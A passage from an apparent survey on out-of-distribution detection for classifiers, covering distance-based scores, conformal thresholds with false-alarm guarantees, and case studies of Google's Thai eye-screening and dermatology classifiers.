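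A developer can try to correct for sampling density by dividing an input's distance to its nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour, but the results so far are not encouraging. Dalitz reports that Tax and Duin found in 1998 that this ratio did not detect outliers, and in 2000 that it worked on one data set with very few examples per class. In Angiulli's tests, the ratio did worse than his own rule on every data set. Sun and colleagues tested a related score, the local outlier factor, on CIFAR-10 and measured an FPR95 of 40%, compared with 11% for the plain distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. However, CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so this test provides little evidence about unequal classes like those in the dog example.

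### Combining neighbours with the Mahalanobis distance

In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) add a nearest-neighbour distance to a Mahalanobis distance. They compute the neighbour distance with Sun and colleagues' method. The Mahalanobis distance uses different features, the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer (a layer of units such as ReLUs). These features retain information about earlier layers and about the size of the signals, which normalisation removes from the neighbour distance. The Mahalanobis distance uses a single centroid for all the training data. It also adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which makes it less sensitive to directions with little variance.

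Leaving out a constant and turning the sign around so that outliers score higher, the combined score is

√n · log(δₖ) + D²/2

where δₖ is the k-th nearest distance, D the Mahalanobis distance and n the number of features. With 512 features, doubling the neighbour distance adds 15.7 to the score, as much as adding 31 to D². Rajasekaran and colleagues say that they avoid weights because users would have to choose them arbitrarily, but the factor √n is itself a weight. An estimate of the log-density from the neighbours would use a factor of about n, which would give the neighbour part over 20 times as much influence. They acknowledge that the combination does not adapt to the data.

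The table gives the AUROC of each part and of the combination.

| Ordinary images | Outliers | Mahalanobis part | Neighbours | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

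The combination helps most with far outliers in the CIFAR tests. For near outliers the gains are small, and on CIFAR-100 the combination does worse than neighbours alone. The results for single outlier sets show why. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary images and house numbers as the outliers, the Mahalanobis part scored 0.988, neighbours 0.842 and the combination 0.977. With handwritten digits as the outliers, the Mahalanobis part scored 0.604, neighbours 0.824 and the combination 0.777. The combination came close to the better part in both cases but did not match it, so it is useful mainly to a developer who does not know which outliers to expect.

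### Standing on a common benchmark

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that tests many outlier scores on the same networks and images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods and found that none was best on every data set. The table gives the AUROC for the scores most relevant here, all on networks with standard training.

| Outlier score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
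|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.90 |

Nearest neighbours do well on the small data sets. On ImageNet, they do well with far outliers but worse than confidence with near ones. The figure of 0.71 is well below the 0.81 in the *COMBOOD* table, mainly because the two tests used different outliers. For ImageNet, Rajasekaran and colleagues used the groups from the benchmark's first version, where iNaturalist is a near outlier set. Zhang and colleagues count it as far and use two harder sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, as near outliers.

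In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran a newer comparison on the same benchmark, averaging the ImageNet results over three networks and five outlier sets. Distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.79, below the 0.82 of plain confidence. It was the best of twelve methods on Textures, with 0.94, but scored only 0.57 on SSB-hard, little better than chance. The relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features reached 0.87. Distance to centroids, corrected for feature length and for directions that do not separate the classes, now outperforms distance to neighbours on ImageNet.

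Pasarkar and Dieng's own method has the highest average, 0.885. It scores an input by how much adding it to a class would increase that class's diversity. In practice, it compares the direction of the input's features with the main direction of each likely class and weights the results by the network's class probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng added similar weights to the relative Mahalanobis distance, its average rose from 0.868 to 0.883. Most of their method's advantage over that distance on ImageNet therefore seems to come from also using the network's confidence. Their method is still much faster, taking 0.8 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 65 for the unweighted relative distance.

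## A threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Researchers can compare outlier scores without choosing a threshold, but a working classifier needs one to decide when to abstain. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) describes a classifier whose developer chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. For each input, the classifier returns a set of plausible labels. For example, {Husky} is an ordinary prediction, while {Labrador, Retriever} means the input is ambiguous. If no label fits, the set is empty, and the classifier treats the input as an outlier and abstains.

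### The conformal p-value

The method uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. Suppose that a developer has a calibration set of n ordinary examples. The conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's) / (n + 1)

The classifier abstains if p is at most a chosen level α. If 3 of 99 calibration examples score at least as high as the input, p is 4/100 = 0.04, and the classifier abstains at the 5% level. If 10 do, p is 0.11 and the classifier makes a prediction.

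A short proof shows that this rule rejects an ordinary input with a probability of at most α.

1. Put the ordinary input's score together with the n calibration scores. The input is equally likely to have the highest of the n + 1 scores, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
2. If there are no ties and the input has the r-th highest score, then r − 1 calibration scores are higher, so p = r/(n + 1).
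3. The classifier therefore abstains only if r is at most α(n + 1). No more than α(n + 1) of the n + 1 equally likely ranks meet this condition, so the probability of abstaining is at most α.

Ties can only raise p, which makes a false alarm less likely.

The first step assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally probable. This holds if the input and the calibration examples are independent draws from the same distribution and the developer did not use the calibration examples to train the score. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution, whereas the mean-plus-Z cut-off used in chemistry has a known false-alarm rate only if the shape is known. The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the quality of the score either. A random score would also give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of the outliers.

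The 1 in the formula slightly changes where the threshold should be set. With 1,000 calibration examples, the usual threshold at the 950th lowest score gives an average false-alarm rate of 51/1,001, or 5.09%. Moving it to the 951st lowest reduces the rate to 50/1,001, just under 5%. Since p is never below 1/(n + 1), a classifier with fewer than 19 calibration examples can never abstain at the 5% level.

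### Unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but most developers have only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Bates, Candès and colleagues describe how much the false-alarm rate varies between sets. If the scores have no ties, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

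For 99 examples and a level of 5%, this distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Nearly one in ten calibration sets gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Lower levels need more examples because the standard deviation relative to the mean is roughly 1/√(nα). Even with 1,600 examples, a developer who aims for 1% may well get more than 1.5%.

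Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter p-value for developers who want assurance about their own calibration set. They raise each p-value enough that the false-alarm rate has, for example, a 90% probability of staying within the chosen level. This holds for all levels at once, so the developer can choose the level after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version of the method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The higher p-values make the classifier abstain less often and miss more outliers.

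### How Guan and Tibshirani build the label sets

Guan and Tibshirani compute a separate p-value for each class, using only that class's calibration examples. Their score also uses a batch of new, unlabeled inputs, so the method suits a developer who has many inputs to classify at once.

1. Randomly split the labelled training examples into two halves, and do the same with the new inputs.
2. For each class, train a program on the first halves to distinguish the examples of that class from the new inputs.
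3. Use this program to score the new inputs in the second half, along with the labelled examples of the class in the second half, which serve as the calibration set.
4. Compute the p-value of each new input for each class, and remove a label from the input's set if its p-value is below α.
5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every new input gets a set of labels.

The outlier score of an input x for class k is an estimate of

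f_new(x) / (f_k(x) + f_new(x))

where f_k is the density of class k and f_new is the density of the new inputs. The score is 0.5 where the two densities are equal and 0.99 where the new inputs are 100 times denser. A group of outliers in the batch raises f_new in a region where every f_k is low, so its members get high scores for every class. With the true densities, no other score that meets the same guarantee would put fewer wrong labels in the sets on average.

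The guarantee applies to each class separately. At a level of 5%, the set for a Dachshund includes "Dachshund" with at least 95% probability, so at most 5% of Dachshunds get an empty set. A single threshold for all breeds does not ensure this, as the earlier example with few Dachshunds showed. Calculating p-values separately for each breed does, but each breed then needs enough calibration examples of its own.

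### What the experiments found

In a simulation, Guan and Tibshirani compared their score with two others at a level of 5%. Each input had ten measurements, and the two classes differed only in the first measurement. Outliers made up a third of the new inputs and differed from the first class only in the second measurement.

| What the score compares | Outliers given an empty set | Ordinary inputs given only the correct label | True label included (class 1 / class 2) |
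|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (density of the class alone) | 46% | 57% | 96% / 97% |
| The class with all the training data | 20% | 94% | 94% / 95% |
| The class with the new inputs | 84% | 95% | 96% / 97% |

All three scores kept the true label about as often as guaranteed, but the share of outliers they detected ranged from 20% to 84%. The density score gives all ten measurements equal weight, although only the first separates the classes. The score that uses all the training data compares the classes only with each other, so it gives most outliers the label of the class they resemble.

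Guan and Tibshirani then trained classifiers on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten digits. Their method was the best at refusing the digits 6 to 9, but it was slightly less accurate on the known digits than the comparison with all the training data.

The paper's largest test used network connections from a 1999 contest. The training data contained normal connections and two kinds of attack, while the new inputs also included other kinds of attack. A random forest correctly labelled 99.999% of the connections of known kinds as normal or attack, but it called more than half of the new attacks normal. With the level set at 0.05%, the conformal method abstained on 8,581 of the 8,753 new attacks and called 171 of them normal. Its detection rate was therefore 98.0%, although the paper's text gives 97.3%. It also abstained on 142 of the 242,635 connections of known kinds, or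 0.06%.

The random forest's accuracy on the known kinds shows that these connections were unusually easy to tell apart. The score also had thousands of new attacks to learn from, and it would have far less data on a kind of attack that occurred only once in a batch. Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new input to future work.

### Empty sets that do not indicate outliers

An empty prediction set is good evidence of an outlier only if the score measures how much an input differs from the training data. *Beyond Heuristics* applies conformal prediction to QSAR models of chemical toxicity. Its example model labels a substance as a non-sensitiser, weak sensitiser or strong sensitiser of the skin. A prediction set containing both kinds of sensitiser is informative because it rules out "non-sensitiser". The paper takes an empty set to mean that the molecule is unlike anything in the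 calibration set.

That interpretation is doubtful for LAC, the algorithm it refers to, which scores each label by one minus the model's probability for it. If the model is accurate, the calibration examples might lead LAC to keep only labels with a probability of at least 0.6. A molecule with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then gets an empty set because it is ambiguous. But an unfamiliar molecule still gets a label if the model is confident, as with the probability-based domain described earlier. The simulation by Guan and Tibshirani also supports this doubt, since the score that compared the classes only with each other caught just 20% of the outliers.

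A developer can avoid the problem by testing for outliers separately. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* does this for programs that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. It uses similar probability-based scores for its label sets, but also calibrates an anomaly detector.

### When the calibration set is out of date

The guarantee fails if ordinary inputs change after the developer collects the calibration set, because the old and new examples are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the outlier scores of ordinary scans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold rejects 5% of them. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%. If it lowers every score by 0.5, the rate falls to 1.6%, but scans that show something new may also score lower and go undetected.

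A change in class proportions can have a similar effect. For example, a single threshold might reject 1% of class A and 21% of class B. If 80% of the calibration examples are from class A, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If the proportions are later reversed, the rate rises to 17%, even though the inputs within each class are distributed as before. Guan and Tibshirani's method allows for this by giving each class its own p-value. It still requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same, and they leave small changes within classes to later work.

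Developers can test whether the calibration set is still suitable by having people check which inputs are ordinary in a random sample of recent ones, including those the classifier accepted. If the sample contains 500 ordinary inputs, a classifier set to a 5% false-alarm rate should have rejected about 25 of them. If it rejected 50, developers should replace the calibration set with recent examples. The total number of rejections is a weaker test because it also rises when there are more real outliers.

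### How many of the flagged inputs are outliers

When outliers are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate matches its target. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a classifier that catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 80 outliers and 495 ordinary inputs. Only about 14% of the flagged inputs are outliers.

If each flag leads to time-consuming work, such as reviewing a bank transaction and calling the customer, the developer may prefer to limit the share of flags that are false. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold for a whole batch of m inputs.

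1. Choose the largest acceptable share of false flags, q.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th lowest p-value is at most rq/m.
4. Flag the r inputs with the lowest p-values.

For example, ten inputs might have the p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With q = 20%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and so on. The fourth p-value is within its limit and all the later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure flags the first four inputs. Even if all ten were ordinary, on average at most 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 of them would have a p-value of 0.08 or less, and 0.8 is 20% of the four flagged.

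This reasoning is only a sketch, because the p-values all use the same calibration set and so depend on each other. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new input gets a lower p-value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling false flags. Bates and colleagues proved that the dependence is positive in a sense that keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure valid. The expected share of flags that are false is at most q times the share of inputs that are ordinary. Like the false-alarm guarantee, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

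Other procedures fail because of the dependence. Fisher's combination test, which could serve as an alarm for drift, adds the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues showed that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate exceeds 71%. They also derived a correction that restores the 5% rate on average.

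Controlling the share of false flags takes a large calibration set. With 10,000 inputs, q = 10% and 999 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. The procedure flags inputs at that value only if there are at least 100 of them. With 9,999 calibration examples, ten inputs at the lowest value are enough.

### Why missed outliers have no guaranteed limit

No method can guarantee catching a given share of outliers without an assumption about what they are like. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 5% accepts a region containing 95% of ordinary inputs. It misses every outlier that falls in that region, which could be all of them. If the outliers have the same distribution as ordinary inputs, any rule with that false-alarm rate misses 95% of them.

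Partial overlap between the distributions of ordinary inputs and outliers also limits detection, even for a developer who knows both distributions. Suppose the only measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary inputs, and the same curve shifted upwards for outliers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best rule catches 26% of the outliers if the shift is 1 and 99% if it is 4.

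Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied outlier detection using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which asks whether enough training examples will bring a program close to the best possible performance. They derived a condition that any learnable case must meet and used it to prove that outlier detection cannot be learned in several settings. They also found that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, so some methods could still work on real data.

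*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single training-set size that suffices in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the size depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition. Suppose ordinary inputs fill an interval and every outlier lies at least a distance g outside it. With enough training points, a nearest-neighbour rule can use a threshold smaller than g and catch every outlier with few false alarms. But for any fixed number of training points, there is a g too small for the rule to work, so a developer who doesn't know g cannot tell whether the training set is large enough.

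To estimate what fraction of outliers their classifier catches, Guan and Tibshirani assume that each class has a region where no outliers occur. They use the number of new inputs in each region to estimate how many inputs in the whole batch belong to that class, and they count the rest of the batch as outliers. Suppose they estimate that 9,900 of 10,000 new inputs are ordinary and that 5% of ordinary inputs get an empty set. They would then expect 495 empty sets from ordinary inputs. If the classifier returned 575, they would attribute the other 80 to the 100 outliers, for an estimated detection rate of 80%.

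When outliers are rare, a small error in the estimated number of ordinary inputs changes this result greatly. If the estimate is 9,800 instead of 9,900, the same calculation gives 85 of 200 outliers caught, or 43%. The estimate worked well on the network connections, where 3.5% of the new inputs were outliers. Guan and Tibshirani chose the 0.05% level because they estimated it would catch 95% of the new attacks, and it caught 98%.

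### Thresholds from extreme-value theory

A conformal threshold cannot target a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so a developer with 1,000 calibration examples cannot aim for one false alarm in 10,000. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. It shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow one family of curves. If a share s of ordinary scores exceeds some high value t, the share that exceeds t + z is approximately

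s × (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale of the tail and ξ determines its shape. When ξ is 0, the second factor becomes exp(−z/σ).

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, apply this theory to nearest-neighbour distances in feature space. For each class, they measure how far each training image lies from its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class, then fit the curve only to the distances above a cut-off. The classifier abstains if a new image's distance to its predicted class is extreme according to that class's curve. Separate curves allow for classes that are more spread out than others.

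The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the tail, ξ. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 distances exceed 0.5 and that σ is 0.1. For one false alarm in 10,000, the threshold is 1.12 if ξ is 0 and 1.73 if ξ is 0.2. Fifty distances are too few to distinguish these two shapes reliably. A conformal threshold avoids the problem because it doesn't extrapolate.

The confidence level in this method applies only to distances above the cut-off, so it is also not the false-alarm rate for all ordinary images. If 5% of a class's distances exceed the cut-off and the classifier rejects the top 5% of the fitted tail, it rejects only 0.25% of the class's images. The curve is also fitted to the distances of training images, so, as with any threshold set on training data, the classifier may reject more new images than the curve predicts. Atienza and colleagues report AUROC and a version of FPR95 but do not compare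 the chosen level with the actual false-alarm rate.

On ImageNet, the method had a slightly lower AUROC than the plain nearest-neighbour distance on four of five outlier sets, with an average of 0.81 against 0.82. Atienza and colleagues suggest this is because each curve is estimated from only one class's images. But when they kept only a small part of the CIFAR-100 training set, their method's detection stayed stable, while detection with the plain distance became much worse.

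### Tuning on sample outliers

A developer who has examples of outliers can choose the threshold that best separates them from ordinary inputs. That threshold depends on which outliers the developer has. If ordinary inputs score below 20 and the sample outliers score above 30, a threshold of 25 separates them perfectly. But if the outliers in actual use score between 15 and 24, the classifier accepts all of them.

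Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, measured this effect in experiments that each used a set of ordinary images, a set of outliers for tuning and a set of different outliers for testing. They ran 308 experiments for each method, with equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

A network trained to separate ordinary images from the tuning outliers was nearly perfect on new images from the same two sources, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on different outliers. ODIN, which has far fewer settings to tune, was the best method on larger and more varied photographs, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Nearest-neighbour distance between raw pixels did well on small images of digits and clothing but performed close to chance on larger photographs.

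These networks are old, and newer ones separate many kinds of outliers better, so the accuracies are a poor guide to current systems. The risk of overfitting to the sample outliers remains, because it comes from the choice of examples. Lee and colleagues' tuning results for Mahalanobis distance show the same risk.

Developers can still train or tune the score on sample outliers and keep the false-alarm guarantee, as long as they set the threshold with separate ordinary examples. The conformal proof holds for any score, so outliers of an unexpected kind may reduce the detection rate but cannot raise the false-alarm rate.

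## Poor eye photographs and unfamiliar skin diseases

Medical developers often know roughly which outliers to expect, which makes tuning a classifier on sample outliers less risky. Eye clinics produce blurred photographs every day, and skin clinics keep records of diseases too rare to have their own label. Google researchers trained two classifiers on such examples. One grades diabetic eye disease and rejects poor-quality photographs, which are a form of measurement error. The other recognises common skin diseases and flags those missing from its list, a problem that comes from a narrow training set.

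### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can prevent the worst outcomes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). Half of these doctors practised in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from a provincial hospital. The national screening programme aimed to reach at least 60% of people with diabetes but screened fewer than half each year.

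*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a doctor elsewhere. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and received results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. Google's classifier could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

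To see how the classifier worked in practice, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while a parallel study measured the classifier's accuracy.

The classifier rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that blurs and dark areas can hide parts of the eye that the classifier needs for a definite result.

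Google's researchers had reason to expect a figure of this size. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues planned their earlier test on archived Thai photographs, they assumed that 20% would be ungradable. The human grader, the classifier or both rejected 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) as ungradable. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports that doctors in a French network of 40 screening centres, working without a classifier, found an average of 9.84% ungradable between 2004 and 2017. The cameras and patients differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

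### What refusal cost patients and nurses

Under the original study protocol, patients whose photographs were refused were automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it.

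NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses, worried about the time, cost and travel a referral would involve, also discouraged patients from taking part in the study. Coverage and false-alarm rates are calculated only from photographs that reach the classifier, so they omit patients who stayed away for this reason.

The share of refused photographs can also understate the share of affected patients. Suppose a nurse photographs both of each patient's eyes and the classifier refuses 20% of the photographs. If the refusals are independent, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients have at least one refused photograph. If refusals always come in pairs, for instance because poor lighting spoils both photographs, the share is 20%.

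Refusals can cause more needless referrals than false positives do. In the 2019 test, the classifier correctly cleared 95.6% of the gradable photographs that showed no disease needing referral. If a clinic screens 1,000 patients without such disease, with one photograph each, and the classifier refuses a fifth of the photographs, the clinic would refer 200 patients because of refusals and about 35 of the other 800 because of false positives. Refusals would then cause 85% of the needless referrals, and the clinic would correctly send home 76.5% of these patients instead of 95.6%.

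The researchers changed the protocol during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each refused photograph alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The reviews also used some of the specialist time that the classifier was supposed to save. In the example, specialists would review 200 cases for every 1,000 patients without disease.

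Slow internet connections at several clinics caused delays as well as refusals did, because the classifier ran on a remote server. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

### How the classifier learned to refuse

The classifier learned to recognize poor photographs from doctors' labels. *Deep Learning on Retina Images as Screening Tool for Diagnostic Decision Support* (2018) describes the 128,175 photographs behind Google's first version. A group of 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees rated each one three to seven times. The doctors judged the severity of the disease and the photograph's gradability, meaning whether it was clear enough to grade.

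Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a successor on more than 1.6 million photographs. Its outputs included gradability, the severity of retinopathy, and the presence of macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. The version in the 2019 test had a separate gradability output for each of the two conditions and an overall score for image quality. Each gradability output is a number between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold for it. The classifier in the clinics probably worked the same way, since it rejected photographs below a set level of quality.

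Judging whether a photograph is gradable differs from measuring its distance to the training data, and either method can accept a photograph that the other would reject. A blurred photograph may have many close neighbours in the training set, because screening produces so many blurred photographs. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce Google's first results, cites an estimate that only 75% of the photographs in a large public collection from American screening clinics were gradable. A new blurred photograph could therefore get an ordinary distance score, although a doctor could not grade it. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, is far from every retinal photograph, but a network that learned gradability only from retinas might give it any gradability score.

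The labels also depend on human judgment. Beede notes that clinicians' judgments of which photographs are gradable vary with their equipment and experience. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked retinal specialists to settle about 1,000 cases in which the classifier and the Thai grader disagreed on whether a photograph was clear enough to grade for retinopathy. The specialists agreed with the classifier in 70.9% of these cases and with the grader in 29.0%. For macular edema, they agreed with each about equally often.

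This is good evidence that the classifier judged photograph quality for retinopathy better than the people who normally judged it. It does not show how many of the classifier's refusals were mistaken, because the disagreements could include photographs that the classifier accepted and the grader refused.

Some measurement errors pass a quality check. Krause and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists with a consensus that retinal specialists reached by discussion. Image artifacts caused 20% of the ophthalmologists' errors. A speck of dust on the lens, for example, can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease. The rest of the photograph may be sharp, and the same speck can appear in every photograph from that camera.

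A clear photograph can also be hard to grade because it falls between two levels of severity, which is a reason for ambiguity abstention. In the 2019 test, the classifier gave many more false positives than the human graders when its highest confidence was below 0.7. Sending these photographs to a human grader might help, but better lighting would not.

### The later trial and current devices

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested a deep learning classifier on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retinal specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. The classifier detected 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it.

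The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. That total combines all the reasons for referral, so it doesn't show how many referrals resulted from refusals. The trial also excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph, who would have been among the hardest to screen.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe several advantages of the classifier as "implied but unproven", including that it judges gradability more objectively than staff who are short of time. They also point out that problems with cameras and their operators had no validated solutions, and that a patient whom the classifier refers may have no specialist to go to.

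Staff using IDx-DR, an American device, first photograph the eye without eye drops. If the device cannot assess the photograph, they use drops to widen the pupils, since small pupils are a likely cause of a poor image, and try again. With this procedure, the device could grade 96.1% of participants in the 900-person trial that led to its authorisation in the United States. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) credits the trial with showing that such a system could work as a regulated clinical device as well as a research model.

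Whether a second photograph helps depends on why the first one failed. If 20% of photographs fail because the patient happened to move, a second attempt leaves 0.2² = 4% of eyes without a usable photograph. If the patient has small pupils or a cataract, the second attempt will probably fail too. Drops can widen small pupils, but not every clinic can use them. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* explains that field workers in poorer countries often use handheld cameras and can't routinely widen pupils because of restrictive policies. It cites a report that this lowers the share of gradable photographs by about 20%.

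The 2026 article lists standardised photography as one reason eye screening suits automation. But standardisation can fall short in practice. The Thai clinics all took the same kind of photograph, yet lighting and time pressure varied. Approval rules did little to expose the problem. According to MIT Technology Review, American and European standards in 2020 focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require that a system improve patients' outcomes. A developer who measures accuracy only on gradable photographs leaves out every patient whose photograph the classifier rejects.

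A quality check also can't detect an unfamiliar disease. A doctor may be able to grade a sharp photograph of an eye with age-related macular degeneration, but a classifier trained only on diabetic eye disease has no label for that condition. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues excluded all ungradable photographs and patients whose other retinal diseases prevented grading. They acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the classifier's measured performance and say developers should address them before using it without human supervision.

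### Skin diseases missing from the list

Skin classifiers often face this problem because there are hundreds of rare skin diseases, which together are quite common. An earlier classifier from Google learned to distinguish 26 common skin conditions, which made up about 80% of the cases in a set of photographs that clinics had sent to dermatologists. The other 20% were conditions with too few examples to train on. A classifier with only the 26 labels must mislabel all of those cases unless it abstains.

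In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise a case as an outlier without having seen that disease before. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs taken by medical assistants with ordinary digital cameras. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as ordinary and the other 199, some with only a single case, as outliers.

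They then divided the 199 rare conditions into three groups, so that no rare disease in the test appeared in training.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Cases of common conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The researchers used the validation group to choose the training settings. Its diseases also differed from those in the test group, so the researchers did not tune the classifier on the same outliers they later tested it on, unlike Lee and colleagues, who had done so with the Mahalanobis distance. No patient appeared in more than one group. Each rare condition was rated low, medium or high for the worst outcome without treatment, and the researchers kept the mix of ratings and skin types similar across the groups.

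Poor eye photographs and unfamiliar skin diseases are near outliers, because the photographs come from the same clinics and cameras as the ordinary ones, and a rare rash can look much like a common one. Most earlier studies of outliers in dermatology used easier examples, such as poor photographs or images that did not show skin.

### Training on examples of outliers

The general method is called Outlier Exposure, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), by Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced it. The developer collects a set of outlier examples and adds a second term to the training loss:

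total loss = average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average outlier loss on outlier examples

The number λ sets how much the outlier examples count. For a classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability, so training lowers its confidence on outliers. At test time, low confidence is the sign of an outlier. Hein and colleagues use the same idea when they train on noise images.

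One such loss is the average of −ln p over all the labels, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to each label. For example, when the four-breed dog classifier is trained on a photograph of a cat, the loss is 3.46 if it assigns one breed a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when it assigns each breed 0.25.

A single "abstain" label has to cover examples that may have little in common, such as hair loss, a nail infection and a rare tumour. Guha Roy and colleagues therefore gave each of the 68 rare skin conditions in the training data its own label, for a total of 94 labels including the common conditions. They calculate a new case's outlier score by adding the probabilities of the 68 rare labels.

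Their loss, called hierarchical outlier detection, has two parts:

loss = −ln P(correct condition) + λ × −ln P(correct group)

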